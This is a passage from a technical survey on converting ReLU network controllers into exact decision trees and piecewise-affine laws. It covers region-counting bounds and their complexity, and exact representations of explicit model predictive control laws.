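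The bound holds for any tree without empty leaves, regardless of the algorithm that produces it. Chang and colleagues' method has the practical advantage of never building the empty branches.

### What the EC-DT experiments measured

In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) generate all 2^N leaves for a network with N hidden neurons. Their algorithm, EC-DT (Exact-Convertible Decision Tree), turns each leaf into a rule and then deletes the rules whose inequalities contradict each other. This took 2 seconds for a network with 10 hidden neurons, 34 minutes for 20 and almost 24 days for 30. Adding ten neurons multiplies the time by about 1,000 because it multiplies the number of leaves by 2^10 = 1,024.

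The main experiments used networks with two hidden layers of five neurons each, which have 1,024 conceivable patterns. Across 20 problems, the average number of rules ranged from about 10 to 282. For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues fitted trees to the networks' behaviour with C5, a standard learning algorithm that tests one input at a time. They measured fidelity, the share of sample inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. EC-DT's fidelity was 100% on every problem.

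| Problem | EC-DT rules | C5 leaves | C5 fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherding, driving | 282 | 1,098 | 92.7% |
| Shepherding, collecting | 232 | 791 | 94.2% |
| Points inside or outside a circle | 13.4 | 38.7 | 97.5% |
| Skin colour | 28.9 | 48.3 | 91.9% |
| Banknotes | 45.7 | 12.1 | 98.9% |
| Room occupancy | 13.5 | 2.5 | 99.95% |

In the shepherding task, a simulated sheepdog moves in one of four directions to collect stray sheep or drive the flock to a target. EC-DT needed about a quarter as many leaves as C5 and was more faithful to the network. A likely reason is that the boundaries between actions run diagonally through the state space, so C5 has to approximate them with many small steps. Exact trees are not always smaller. For room occupancy, two or three leaves reproduced almost all the network's decisions, while the exact tree needed 13 or 14.

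The 100% figure is weaker evidence of exactness than it looks, because Nguyen and colleagues report pruning the trees after generating them, using the same pessimistic pruning as C5. That method replaces a subtree with a single leaf when doing so does not increase the estimated error on the data. Unlike deleting contradictory rules, this can change the output for inputs outside the data, so a pruned tree can agree with the network on every sample without being equivalent to it.

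The rule counts suggest that some reachable leaves disappeared. The circle problem has two inputs, and five lines in general position cut the plane into 16 regions before the second layer divides them further, yet the average was only 13.4 rules. Pruning leaves that no sample reached could explain the lower count. However, some of the networks may have had degenerate neurons, or the count may have left out regions beyond the square that contained the data.

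The proof that the tree is exact comes from its construction, and it applies to EC-DT only when the C5-style pruning is left out. Testing on sampled points can only bound how often a tree and its network disagree. Each test set for the circle problem had 1,000 points. If the two agree on 1,000 independent points, we can conclude with 95% confidence that they disagree on less than about 0.3% of inputs drawn from the same distribution.

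### Keeping only the branches that data reach

Monke and colleagues' algorithm, RENTT (Runtime Efficient Network to Tree Transformation), runs the training samples through the network, records their activation patterns layer by layer, and creates nodes only for the patterns that occurred. This avoids the 2^N branches without solving any linear programs.

This is much faster than EC-DT. In tests on three small classification datasets, run time grew roughly as x^1.3 to x^1.5, where x is the number of hidden neurons, compared with a fitted exponent of about 19 for EC-DT. Memory use grew as x^1.7 to x^1.9. Monke and colleagues extrapolate that a network with 10,000 neurons would need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory.

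The exponent of 19 understates the difference, because EC-DT's run time doubles with each neuron and so eventually outgrows any fixed power of the number of neurons. On the logarithmic plot that Monke and colleagues used, the slope of such a curve keeps rising and passes 19 at about 27 neurons.

RENTT's tree cannot have more leaves than there are samples, because each sample follows a single path. A network trained on 150 samples gives a tree with at most 150 leaves, even if the network has millions of activation regions. RENTT's low exponent therefore does not mean that the networks have few regions.

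On the samples, the tree's output matches the network's up to machine precision. For other inputs, the path may lead to a branch that does not exist, and then the tree has no output. Monke and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding missing branches when an input reaches them, but this requires keeping the original network in memory. They also mention the alternative of removing only branches that no input can reach, as Chang and colleagues do, but they expect this to take significantly more time and memory.

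Such gaps occur even in tiny networks. Aytekin converted a classifier with two inputs and four hidden neurons and found leaves that contained no training data. Aytekin suggests that one could remove these leaves and treat inputs that fall into them as invalid, if the application permits. A controller usually cannot reject inputs this way, because the plant needs a command in every state.

The missing branches are often the most important ones for a verifier. They cover regions where the network has a definite output but no training sample falls. If the tree is used only for verification and the network stays in control, the network will act in those regions even though the proof does not cover them.

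A tree built from samples can still reveal violations. Each leaf has the correct law, and its activation pattern gives the correct region, so any violation in a leaf is also a violation by the network. To prove there are no violations, a verifier has to build the missing branches or show that the closed loop never enters their regions.

### Trees that one can add and subtract

*Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) constructs the complete tree by symbolic execution, a software verification technique that runs a program on a variable instead of a number. The run keeps track of the affine function computed so far and the inequalities that the input must satisfy. At each ReLU, the run splits into two copies, one for each state of the neuron.

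Two simplifications follow, neither of which changes the output for any input. One removes tests whose results are already determined by earlier tests. The other merges subtrees that compute the same function into one shared copy. Schlüter and colleagues call the resulting graph, which has no cycles, a Typed Affine Decision Structure (TADS). It is "typed" because each structure records how many inputs and outputs it has, which determines which structures can be combined.

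These structures can be added, subtracted and scaled because affine functions can. Adding two of them means replacing each leaf of the first with a copy of the second, then adding the replaced leaf's affine function to the one at each leaf of the copy. Subtraction works the same way, and scaling changes only the leaves.

We can use this to compare the four-region controller from the first section, u = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with the linear law u = x2. The linear law is a structure with a single leaf, so the difference has the same four regions as the controller. Subtracting x2 from the controller's laws 2·x2, x1 + x2, x2 − x1 and 0 gives x2, x1, −x1 and −x2. If both states lie between −1 and 1, the two controllers differ by at most 1, and they differ by exactly 1 at the corner (1, 1).

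The same calculation can show whether two networks are equivalent, or whether their outputs always stay within a set tolerance. If they do not, the difference structure gives the exact set of inputs where they diverge. An engineer could use this to check a retrained or compressed controller against the original. Unlike a ReLU network, a TADS can also represent functions that jump, so it can represent controllers that choose among actions.

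The main limit is size, because the combined structure can be as large as the product of the two originals. Comparing two controllers with 10,000 regions each may produce up to 100 million combinations, though many will be empty. A TADS also has no standard form, so two that look different can compute the same function, and checking whether they do requires this kind of calculation. Schlüter and colleagues considered putting the tests in a fixed order, as is usual for decision diagrams over yes-or-no variables, but this would typically make the structure's size doubly exponential in the number of neurons.

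### Does an exact tree make a network interpretable?

Much of this work aims to make neural networks understandable to people. Schlüter and colleagues argue that a TADS explains a network completely, partly because researchers count decision trees among the interpretable models. But decision trees are easy to read when they are small and test one input at a time, and exact trees are usually large and test several inputs at once.

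The tree for y = x² is a favourable case. Its thresholds are not symmetrical around zero, so the network has not learned the symmetry of x². Its outermost pieces continue as straight lines, so the error grows outside the training range. Aytekin reads both facts correctly from the tree, but with only one input, a plot of the function would also show them.

The skin-colour problem gives a more realistic impression. It has three inputs, the red, green and blue values of part of an image. One C5 rule classifies the area as skin if blue is above 92, green is at most 157 and red is above 231. The corresponding example from EC-DT has 11 inequalities, and the first is

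−0.47·B + 1.51·G + 0.04·R > −5.23.

Nguyen and colleagues agree that such rules are harder to interpret, so they fix the red value and draw the rules as coloured regions instead. This works for two-dimensional slices. Monke and colleagues say that their trees are too complex to understand.

A single leaf is easier to use than the whole tree. Its matrix K shows how strongly the output responds to each input near the current state, and control engineers are used to reading such gains. But getting this matrix doesn't require a tree, because one evaluation of the network gives the activation pattern, which determines the affine law and the region where it applies. Nguyen and colleagues extracted individual rules this way in 3.5 milliseconds on average.

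Monke and colleagues use the entries of K to measure how important each input is. On a network trained to compute 4·x0 + x1 + 0.001·x2, their method correctly returned a weight of 4 for x0. They treat these values as the ground truth and find that popular explanation methods such as SHAP, which compares a prediction with an average one, give very different numbers. They note that the two methods define importance differently, so the disagreement does not show that SHAP is wrong.

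An exact local law can also mislead. At x = 0.2, the network for y = x² computes exactly 2.37·x − 0.50, but this law holds only on a piece 0.21 wide, and the slopes on either side are −1.00 and 0.55. Someone who looked only at this leaf would conclude that the output rises steeply with x, although it falls as x increases from −1.16 to 0.11.

It is still unclear whether exact trees help people in practice. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Monke and colleagues tested their explanations on users, and both leave this to future work.

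## How many regions does a controller network have?

The number of regions depends mainly on a network's number of inputs and neurons. Dividing the same neurons into more layers can enormously raise the maximum possible number of regions, but it makes little difference in the networks researchers have measured. A controller's inputs are usually the entries of the plant's state, so the state dimension matters most.

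### One hidden layer

With one hidden layer of N neurons and d inputs, the regions are the cells that N hyperplanes cut out of d-dimensional space. Their maximum number is the sum from the previous section,

S(N, d) = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d).

To derive it, add the hyperplanes one at a time. Suppose N − 1 lines already divide a plane and we draw one more. The old lines cross the new one at up to N − 1 points, which divide it into up to N segments. Each segment splits one existing region in two, so the new line adds up to N regions. In d dimensions the new hyperplane is itself a space of dimension d − 1. The old hyperplanes divide it into at most S(N − 1, d − 1) parts, each of which splits one region. Therefore

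S(N, d) = S(N − 1, d) + S(N − 1, d − 1),

with S(0, d) = S(N, 0) = 1. Binomial coefficients follow the same rule, C(N, j) = C(N − 1, j) + C(N − 1, j − 1), and adding this up for j from 0 to d gives the formula.

The hyperplanes reach this maximum when they are in general position. In the plane, this means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Almost all choices of weights and biases satisfy this condition. For 32 neurons and two inputs, the maximum is 1 + 32 + 496 = 529 regions.

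| Inputs | Regions with 32 neurons | Regions with 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | 2,081 |
| 4 | 41,449 | 679,121 |
| 12 | 462,411,533 | about 4.2 trillion |

The last row corresponds to a quadrotor, whose standard model has 12 states. Doubling the width multiplies the count by about 4 with two inputs, 16 with four and 9,000 with twelve. When N is much larger than d, S(N, d) is close to N^d / d!. When there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^N, so every possible pattern occurs.

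Biases also affect the number of regions. Without them, every hyperplane passes through the origin, and 32 lines through one point divide the plane into only 64 regions instead of 529.

### The worst case with several layers

For a deeper network with layers of n1, n2, … neurons, multiplying the one-layer bounds, as in the previous section, gives S(n1, d) · S(n2, d) · …. This product assumes that the second layer can divide each first-layer region as freely as it could divide the whole input space. In *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) found a smaller bound by using the fact that neurons that are off pass on no information.

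Take two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each, for which the product bound is 4 · 4 = 16. The first layer creates at most four regions:

- In the region where both neurons are on, their outputs vary in two dimensions, so the second layer can cut the region into four parts.
- In each of the two regions where only one neuron is on, the outputs move along a line. Two second-layer neurons can cut a line at two points, which gives three parts per region.
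- In the region where both are off, the outputs are constant, and the region stays whole.

The total is 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11. In general, Serra and colleagues add up the products

C(n1, j1) · C(n2, j2) · … · C(nL, jL)

over all whole numbers j1, …, jL in which each j is at most d and at most n_k − j_k for every earlier layer k. Here j_k stands for the number of neurons in layer k that are off, and the n_k − j_k neurons that are on limit the dimension of everything that follows.

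This bound equals the product bound if every hidden layer except the last has at least 2d neurons, as in most controllers with a small state. It is lower when early layers are narrow. For example, if the first layer has a single neuron, all later neurons depend only on that neuron's output, so their boundaries in the input space are parallel hyperplanes.

When there are many inputs, splitting the same number of neurons into more layers can lower the maximum number of regions. Two layers of two neurons give at most 11 regions for any number of inputs, while one layer of four neurons can give 16 with four inputs. Serra and colleagues proved that a single layer always has the higher maximum when there are at least as many inputs as neurons in total.

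Most controllers have far fewer inputs than neurons, and in that case the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) showed that deep networks can have many more regions than shallow ones with the same number of neurons. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) strengthened this result with a construction that folds the input space.

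A fold in one dimension needs two neurons:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

As x goes from 0 to 1, t rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. The inputs 0.2 and 0.8 both give 0.4, so later layers produce the same output for both, and a bend that the next layer places at 0.4 appears at both inputs. If the next layer applies t again, the function has four pieces on this interval, and each further layer doubles the number. Ten layers with 20 neurons in total produce 1,024 pieces, while a single layer of 20 neurons can produce at most 21.

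For a network with d inputs, Montúfar and colleagues divide each layer except the last into d groups of neurons, and each group folds one coordinate. Each of these layers, if it has n neurons, multiplies the number of regions by (n/d)^d, with n/d rounded down. Serra and colleagues increased this factor to (n/d + 1)^d for layers with at least 3d neurons. The last layer divides the folded space into S(n, d) regions.

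The following table applies these results to 32 neurons and two inputs:

| Hidden layers | Regions in the best known construction | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 32 | 529 | 529 |
| 2 layers of 16 | 11,097 | 18,769 |
| 4 layers of 8 | 578,125 | 1,874,161 |

The upper bounds are therefore not far from the number of regions some networks reach. There is no gap for networks with one input and at least three neurons in every layer. Serra and colleagues proved that the maximum for these networks is exactly (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)…(nL + 1).

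### How many regions do typical networks have?

Montúfar and colleagues point out that a folding network keeps its regions when its weights change slightly. Random weights therefore have some chance of producing such a network, though the chance may be tiny.

Hanin and Rolnick studied the average instead of the maximum. For networks with random weights and biases and at least as many neurons as inputs, they proved that the average number of regions per unit volume, measured in a sufficiently large cube, is at most

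(T·N)^d / d!,

where N is the total number of neurons. The constant T depends on how steeply the neurons' weighted sums change with the input and on how tightly the biases cluster, but the number of layers does not appear in the formula. For the whole input space, they argue less formally that the average is about N^d / d!, the same as for a single layer. By this estimate, all three networks in the table above would typically have about 512 regions.

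In a network with one input, a new region begins wherever some neuron's weighted sum crosses zero, so a neuron creates many regions only if its sum crosses zero many times. The sum must either swing over a wide range, which requires steep slopes, or make small swings around zero, which requires a carefully chosen bias. The folding network has slopes of ±1,024 after ten layers, and its biases place every fold exactly at the midpoint. Standard random initialisation is unlikely to produce this combination, and Hanin and Rolnick suggest that gradient-based training has difficulty finding it.

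They tested this by training networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 neurons to memorise arbitrary labels for random points in the plane, a task where extra regions should help. The estimate is 96² / 2 = 4,608 regions. The networks started close to this number, and training increased it only by a small constant factor. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the initial weights did not increase it much either. For comparison, the upper bound for this architecture is 148 million, and the folding construction reaches 44 million.

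The theorem applies to trained networks only if T stays moderate during training. Hanin and Rolnick do not prove that it does, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental.

The MountainCar controller that Chang and colleagues converted into a tree has two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons. The product bound allows at most 279,841 activation regions, before any further splits between actions, while the typical estimate is 64² / 2 = 2,048. If the trained network has close to the typical number, that helps explain why the conversion took less than a minute.

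A controller only needs to work in a bounded set of states, and the scale of its biases also affects how many regions overlap that set. Hanin and Rolnick show that multiplying all biases by the same constant enlarges or shrinks the partition without changing the total number of regions. Doubling every bias moves each boundary twice as far from the origin, which can push some regions out of the set.

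### Regions along a trajectory

A controller may use only a tiny fraction of its regions in any one run. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot often used to test learning algorithms, has 17 inputs. A single layer of 64 neurons could divide its state space into about two quadrillion regions. But a 1,000-step run evaluates the controller at only 1,000 states, so it uses at most 1,000 affine laws.

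In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) counted the regions along such trajectories. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train controllers with 32 to 192 neurons on HalfCheetah and three other simulated locomotion tasks. They then joined each state to the next with a straight line and calculated exactly where neurons switched on or off along it. The count therefore includes regions that the line crossed between two time steps, where the controller never computed an action.

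Training only moderately increased the density of regions where the robot spends most of its time, even though smaller regions there could allow finer control. Cohan and colleagues followed the fully trained controller's path and counted the region changes along it for earlier versions of the network. This count rose by only about 50% over the whole of training. Paths produced by random actions crossed boundaries at a similar rate per unit of distance.

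The results differ along the path that each version of the controller takes. Early in training, the robot barely moves, and its path crosses few boundaries. As the robot learns to run, its path through the state space gets longer and crosses more boundaries, but the number of crossings per unit of distance falls. The robot also returns to the same regions with each stride, so the number of region changes exceeds the number of distinct regions it visits.

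The number of crossings was roughly proportional to the number of neurons, with slightly more in deeper networks. A second learning algorithm and a landing task without a repeating gait gave similar results by the end of training. Networks trained to imitate finished HalfCheetah controllers had far fewer crossings, and the number did not generally increase during training. Cohan and colleagues suggest that the networks' initial weights or the order in which they see the data could explain this. The imitation experiment covered only one running task, so it does not show whether controllers that imitate model predictive control also have fewer regions.

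A safety proof needs more than the regions on a few sampled trajectories, but it may not need every region in the domain. Vincent and Schwager trained a network with two layers of 20 neurons to predict the next state of a van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two states. The network has 248 regions. Chaining ten copies gives a network that predicts ten steps ahead and has 33,946 regions. Their algorithm had to visit only 2,735 of these to find the states from which the system reaches a given set around its equilibrium in ten steps, which took one minute instead of 16.

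### How hard is it to count the regions?

An engineer would like to know how many regions there are before listing them. Vincent and Schwager remark that nobody has demonstrated an accurate way to estimate the number without listing the regions. Stargalla and colleagues proved that the problem is hard in general, even for networks with one hidden layer.

Exact counting is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are quick to check. S(N, d) gives the exact count when the hyperplanes are in general position, so the hard cases are networks whose hyperplanes are not. In the proof, the weights encode a graph and all biases are zero, so many hyperplanes intersect in ways that general position rules out. Trained weights rarely produce such intersections, but rounding the weights to a few possible values could make them more common.

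Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one affine piece is NP-complete. Stargalla and colleagues turn a logical formula in n yes-or-no variables into a network with n inputs. Each corner of the cube with coordinates 0 and 1 represents one assignment of the variables. The network outputs zero everywhere except in a small bump around each corner whose assignment satisfies the formula. If no assignment does, the network is zero everywhere and has one piece, so deciding whether there is a second piece amounts to deciding whether the formula can be satisfied.

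Approximate counting is no easier in the worst case. A third hidden layer can shape the bumps so that each contributes exactly 2^n pieces, which gives the network 1 + k·2^n pieces when there are k satisfying assignments. An estimate that may be too low by a factor of nearly 2^n would still show whether k is zero, so even an estimate this rough is NP-hard to compute. Stargalla and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker version of this result for two hidden layers.

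These results for deeper networks apply to affine pieces. Deciding whether there is more than one activation region is trivial, because any first-layer neuron with a nonzero weight creates a boundary. The constructions also need one input per variable, so they do not show that counting is hard for a controller with two states. However, Stargalla and colleagues report that counting affine pieces is W[1]-hard in the input dimension for networks with at least two hidden layers, which suggests that the exponent in the running time has to grow with the number of inputs.

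There are also positive results. A program can count activation regions with little memory by testing all 2^N patterns one after another and storing only a running total, although this takes exponential time. Serra and colleagues avoid testing each pattern separately by using a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with weighted sum s, the program contains the constraints

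s = h − g, 0 ≤ h ≤ M·z, 0 ≤ g ≤ M·(1 − z),

where z is 0 or 1 and M is a number larger than |s| can ever be. If z = 1, then g = 0 and the neuron's output h equals s. If z = 0, the output is zero. Each combination of z values that satisfies the constraints for some input is an activation pattern, and a solver can list these combinations.

Both values of z are possible when s = 0, so the program maximises the smallest output among the neurons that are on, and a pattern counts only if this value is positive. Serra and colleagues used the method to count all regions of digit classifiers with 22 hidden neurons in two layers. Moving neurons from one layer to the other affected the counts asymmetrically, much as the sharper upper bound predicts.

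*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* proves that, for two architectures, checking a property also takes time polynomial in the number of neurons if the number of inputs is fixed. For networks with one hidden layer, an algorithm goes through the regions formed by the neurons' hyperplanes and solves one linear program per output constraint in each region. There are at most S(N, d) regions, and a known method lists them in polynomial time without trying all 2^N activation patterns. The same check can show that one step of a linear plant keeps the state inside a given polyhedron.

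The other architecture, called a two-level lattice network, computes minima of selected groups of affine functions and then takes the maximum of the results. Only the order of the functions' values determines which function gives the output. That order can change only where two functions are equal, so m functions give at most m(m − 1)/2 hyperplanes. With 20 functions and two inputs, there are at most 190 lines and 18,146 regions to check.

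In both cases the running time still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Converting a deep network to a lattice network does not avoid the size problem either, because a folding network computes exponentially many different affine functions and the equivalent lattice network must contain them all.

### Networks that have been fully enumerated

The table below compares complete region counts with the typical estimate N^d / d!. The first four rows come from Vincent and Schwager. The rest come from the 2026 measurements by Yarbrough and colleagues and include times for their program, Hyperlyve.

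| Network | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Typical estimate | Regions found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol model, one step | 2 | 40 (2 layers of 20) | 800 | 248 | – |
| Van der Pol model, ten steps | 2 | 400 (10 copies) | 80,000 | 33,946 | 16 minutes |
| Pendulum model | 3 | – | – | 217 | – |
| Taxiing aircraft, closed loop | 2 | – | – | 93,298 | 44 hours |
| TaxiNet | 2 | 1,064 | 566,000 | 280,217 | 78 seconds |
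| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 (6 layers of 50) | 20 billion | 39,835 | 8 seconds |
| LunarLander | 8 | 128 | 1.8 trillion | 734 | 4.6 seconds |
| Rejoin | 8 | 512 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 6,370,164 | 16 minutes |

The van der Pol and pendulum networks are learned models of a plant rather than controllers, and the pendulum model's third input is the motor torque. The taxiing network is a whole closed loop. Programs, computers and input domains also differ, so the times show what is feasible but cannot be compared directly between the two groups.

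The estimate is too high by a factor of about two to three for the networks with two inputs, and by a factor of at least 500,000 for those with five or eight. One reason is that the estimate covers the whole input space, while these programs list only the regions in a bounded domain. Many neurons may stay on or stay off throughout that domain, and so create no boundaries in it.

In LunarLander, ten of the network's 128 neurons could produce all 734 regions, since ten hyperplanes can divide an eight-dimensional space into as many as 1,013. A controller with eight inputs can therefore have a short exact description if few of its neurons switch within the states it has to handle. An engineer can't tell this in advance from the state dimension or the number of neurons, but can start enumerating the regions and stop if the list grows too long.

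## Can a ReLU network hold an explicit predictive control law exactly?

Model predictive control (MPC) also produces PWA laws when the plant is linear, but their regions come from the constraints of an optimisation problem instead of from neurons. A ReLU network can compute any continuous PWA function, so it can represent such a law exactly. However, the known exact constructions can be very large, and the small networks that engineers train only approximate the law.

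### How constraints create regions

At each step, MPC predicts the plant's behaviour over a horizon of H steps and chooses the inputs u0, u1, … that minimise a cost while keeping states and inputs within limits. It applies only the first input to the plant, then repeats the calculation at the next step.

Suppose the plant is linear and the cost is a weighted sum of squared states and inputs. Every predicted state is then a linear function of the current state x and the planned inputs. Substituting these functions leaves the list of inputs U as the only unknown:

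minimise Uᵀ F U + xᵀ G U subject to C U ≤ c + E x.

This is a quadratic program, which minimizes a quadratic cost under linear constraints, with x as a parameter. Ordinary MPC solves it for one x at a time, while explicit MPC solves it in advance for every x.

A constraint is active if the best U meets it with equality. Suppose we know which constraints are active, and let C_A, c_A and E_A contain only their rows. The best U then satisfies

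2 F U + Gᵀ x + C_Aᵀ λ = 0 and C_A U = c_A + E_A x.

The vector λ has one multiplier per active constraint, and each multiplier measures how quickly the cost would fall if its constraint were relaxed. If the rows of C_A are linearly independent, these linear equations have a single solution, in which U and λ are affine functions of x.

This solution is optimal for exactly the states where no multiplier is negative and U satisfies the remaining constraints. Both conditions are linear inequalities in x, so the states that share a set of active constraints form a convex polyhedron, which control engineers call a critical region. Sets of active constraints thus play the same role as activation patterns. With m constraints there are 2^m possible sets, but usually most of them never occur.

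If the cost penalises every input, the best U is unique and changes continuously with x. The continuity is necessary because a ReLU network cannot represent a law that jumps. The optimal cost, by contrast, is quadratic on each region, so an ordinary ReLU network cannot represent it exactly. *Approximate dynamic programming for constrained linear systems* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2024) approximates it with a network that squares the outputs of its hidden layer.

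### A saturated controller with two neurons

Take the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) with inputs between −1 and 1, a horizon of one step, and the cost (x + u)² + u². Without the limits, the best input is u = −x/2. The limits give two more cases:

| Active constraint | Law | Multiplier | Critical region |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | u = −x/2 | – | −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 |
| u ≤ 1 | u = 1 | −2x − 4 | x ≤ −2 |
| u ≥ −1 | u = −1 | 2x − 4 | x ≥ 2 |

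A network with one hidden layer of two neurons computes the same law:

u = 1 − ReLU(x/2 + 1) + ReLU(x/2 − 1).

When x is below −2, both neurons are off and u = 1. The first neuron switches on at x = −2, which gives u = −x/2. The second switches on at x = 2 and cancels the slope, so u stays at −1. At x = 3, for example, u = 1 − 2.5 + 0.5 = −1.

With a horizon of two steps and the same cost at each step, there are five critical regions. The first input is −0.6·x for x between −5/3 and 5/3 and stays at its limit outside that interval. The second planned input reaches its limit only when |x| exceeds 3, which creates another region on each side. But the plant receives only the first input, and the law for that input still has three pieces, so two neurons are again enough. Critical regions, like activation regions, can outnumber the pieces of the law, and a later section covers how to merge them.

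### Every continuous PWA function is a ReLU network

*Exact ReLU realization of affine one-dimensional refinement iterates* (2026) notes that a single hidden layer can represent a piecewise-affine function of one input exactly, with a width proportional to the number of pieces. The construction starts with the leftmost affine piece and adds one neuron at each breakpoint, weighted by the change in slope.

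With two inputs, this no longer always works. A neuron in the first layer bends the function by the same amount along an entire line. The function max(0, x1, x2) bends along the line x1 = 0 only where x2 is negative, so no sum of such neurons can produce it.

The usual proof for several inputs writes the function as a difference of two convex functions, f = γ − η. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka (2020), in *In Proximity of ReLU DNN, PWA Function, and Explicit MPC*, give an example with one input and five pieces. It comes from a network with two layers of two neurons, although the printed second weight matrix has to be transposed to produce it:

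| Interval | f(x) |
|---|---|
| x ≤ 2/3 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 1 | −1.5·x + 1 |
| 1 to 1.2 | 0.5·x − 1 |
| 1.2 to 2 | 3·x − 4 |
| x ≥ 2 | x |

The slope rises at 1 and 1.2 and falls at 2/3 and 2. The function γ takes the rises and η takes the falls:

γ(x) = max(−x, x − 2, 3.5·x − 5)
η(x) = max(−x, 0.5·x − 1, 2.5·x − 5).

At x = 1.5, γ is 0.25 and η is −0.25. Their difference is 0.5, which equals 3·1.5 − 4.

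With more inputs, f bends along facets instead of at points. Wherever f bends downwards, we can extend the facet to a hyperplane and choose a convex function that bends upwards along it by at least as much. Let η be the sum of these functions. Then γ = f + η has no downward bends, so it is convex. A convex PWA function is the maximum of its affine pieces, because the formula for each piece never exceeds the function anywhere.

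What remains is to compute the maximum of N affine functions f1, …, fN with ReLUs. A network can do this by keeping a running maximum m, starting with m1 = f1:

m_k = f_k + ReLU(m_(k−1) − f_k).

Each layer uses one neuron for this step and d neurons to copy the d inputs to the next layer. ReLU leaves only non-negative numbers unchanged, so one first rescales the domain so that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1.

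Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, apply this argument to MPC. For each control input they use two networks, one for γ and one for η. Each has width d + 1, where d is the number of states, and as many hidden layers as its convex function has pieces, which is one more than the running maximum above needs. Evaluating the networks gives the control input directly, without a search for the current region.

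### More activation regions than pieces

A network built this way can have more activation regions than the law has pieces. In the five-piece example, suppose the network for γ first compares −x with 3.5·x − 5, then compares the larger with x − 2. Its first neuron switches at x = 10/9, where −x and 3.5·x − 5 are equal. But x − 2 is larger than both at that point, so γ does not bend there. The switch splits the piece between 1 and 1.2 into two activation regions with the same law, so the network has six regions instead of five.

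With more inputs, the effect can be much larger. Extending a facet to a full hyperplane makes γ and η bend where f is affine. These bends cancel in the subtraction, but the neurons that produce them still switch. The enumeration methods described earlier would return many regions with identical laws, and one would have to merge them to recover the original partition.

### From a law back to an optimisation problem

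The same split turns any continuous PWA law back into the solution of an optimisation problem. For the five-piece function, Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka introduce two variables and solve

minimise z1 − z2 subject to
z1 ≥ −x, z1 ≥ x − 2, z1 ≥ 3.5·x − 5,
z2 ≤ x, z2 ≤ 1 − 0.5·x, z2 ≤ 5 − 2.5·x.

Minimising lowers z1 to γ(x) and raises z2 to −η(x), so z1 + z2 equals f(x). This is a linear program with x as a parameter. Fahandezh-Saadi and Tomizuka cite a general theorem that every continuous PWA function has such a program, with at most two variables per output. The proof gives a procedure, but they consider it very hard, or even impossible, to implement as an algorithm.

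They suggest that this could help measure how far a trained network is from an optimal MPC law. The recovered program cannot do that by itself, because it is constructed so that the network is optimal for it. The program contains no plant model, horizon or state limits. To find out how much performance the network loses, an engineer still has to compare the network with the original MPC problem.

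### The lattice form

A PWA law can also be written as a maximum of minima of its affine functions, which is called the lattice form. For the saturated controller,

u = max(−1, min(1, −x/2)).

We can find this form by dividing the domain into cells where the affine functions keep the same order from smallest to largest. In each cell, we take the minimum of all the functions that are at least as large as the law there. The law is the maximum of these minima. In the example, the order of 1, −1 and −x/2 changes at −2 and 2. The left and middle cells both give min(1, −x/2), and the right cell gives −1.

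Since min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b), the lattice form also translates into a ReLU network. The saturated controller becomes

u = −1 + ReLU(2 − ReLU(1 + x/2)),

with one neuron in each of two layers. In their later paper on stability, Karg and Lucia append two layers of this kind to an existing network to enforce lower and upper limits on its output. Outputs already within the limits stay the same.

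Other activation functions can make the network smaller. HardTanh leaves numbers between −1 and 1 unchanged and clips everything else to the nearer limit, so a single HardTanh neuron with weight −1/2 computes the whole saturated law. *Exact representation and efficient approximations of linear model predictive control laws* (2024) gives size bounds for HardTanh networks and reports that they usually need substantially fewer layers and neurons than ReLU networks to represent linear predictive control laws exactly. HardTanh is piecewise affine, so the conversion methods from earlier sections still apply.

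### How many hidden layers are necessary?

Karg and Lucia's construction uses one layer per affine piece, but far fewer are enough. Wang and Sun proved in 2005 that every continuous PWA function of d inputs is a sum of terms of the form ±max(g1, …, g(d+1)), where each g is affine. A network can compute all the terms in parallel, so it needs only as many layers as it takes to compute one maximum of d + 1 numbers.

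Comparing the numbers in pairs and keeping the larger of each pair roughly halves how many are left after each layer. Arora, Basu and colleagues concluded in 2018 that ⌈log2(d + 1)⌉ hidden layers suffice (the brackets mean rounding up). Hertrich, Basu and colleagues later conjectured that some functions need this many. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues disproved the conjecture in 2025 by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers instead of three.

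In July 2026, Rueß, Averkov and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, extended this to twelve numbers by computer search. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found different formulas for five to eight numbers, which they published in August. Both groups combine terms such as

max( max(x1, x2) + max(x3, x4), max(x1, x3) + max(x2, x5) ).

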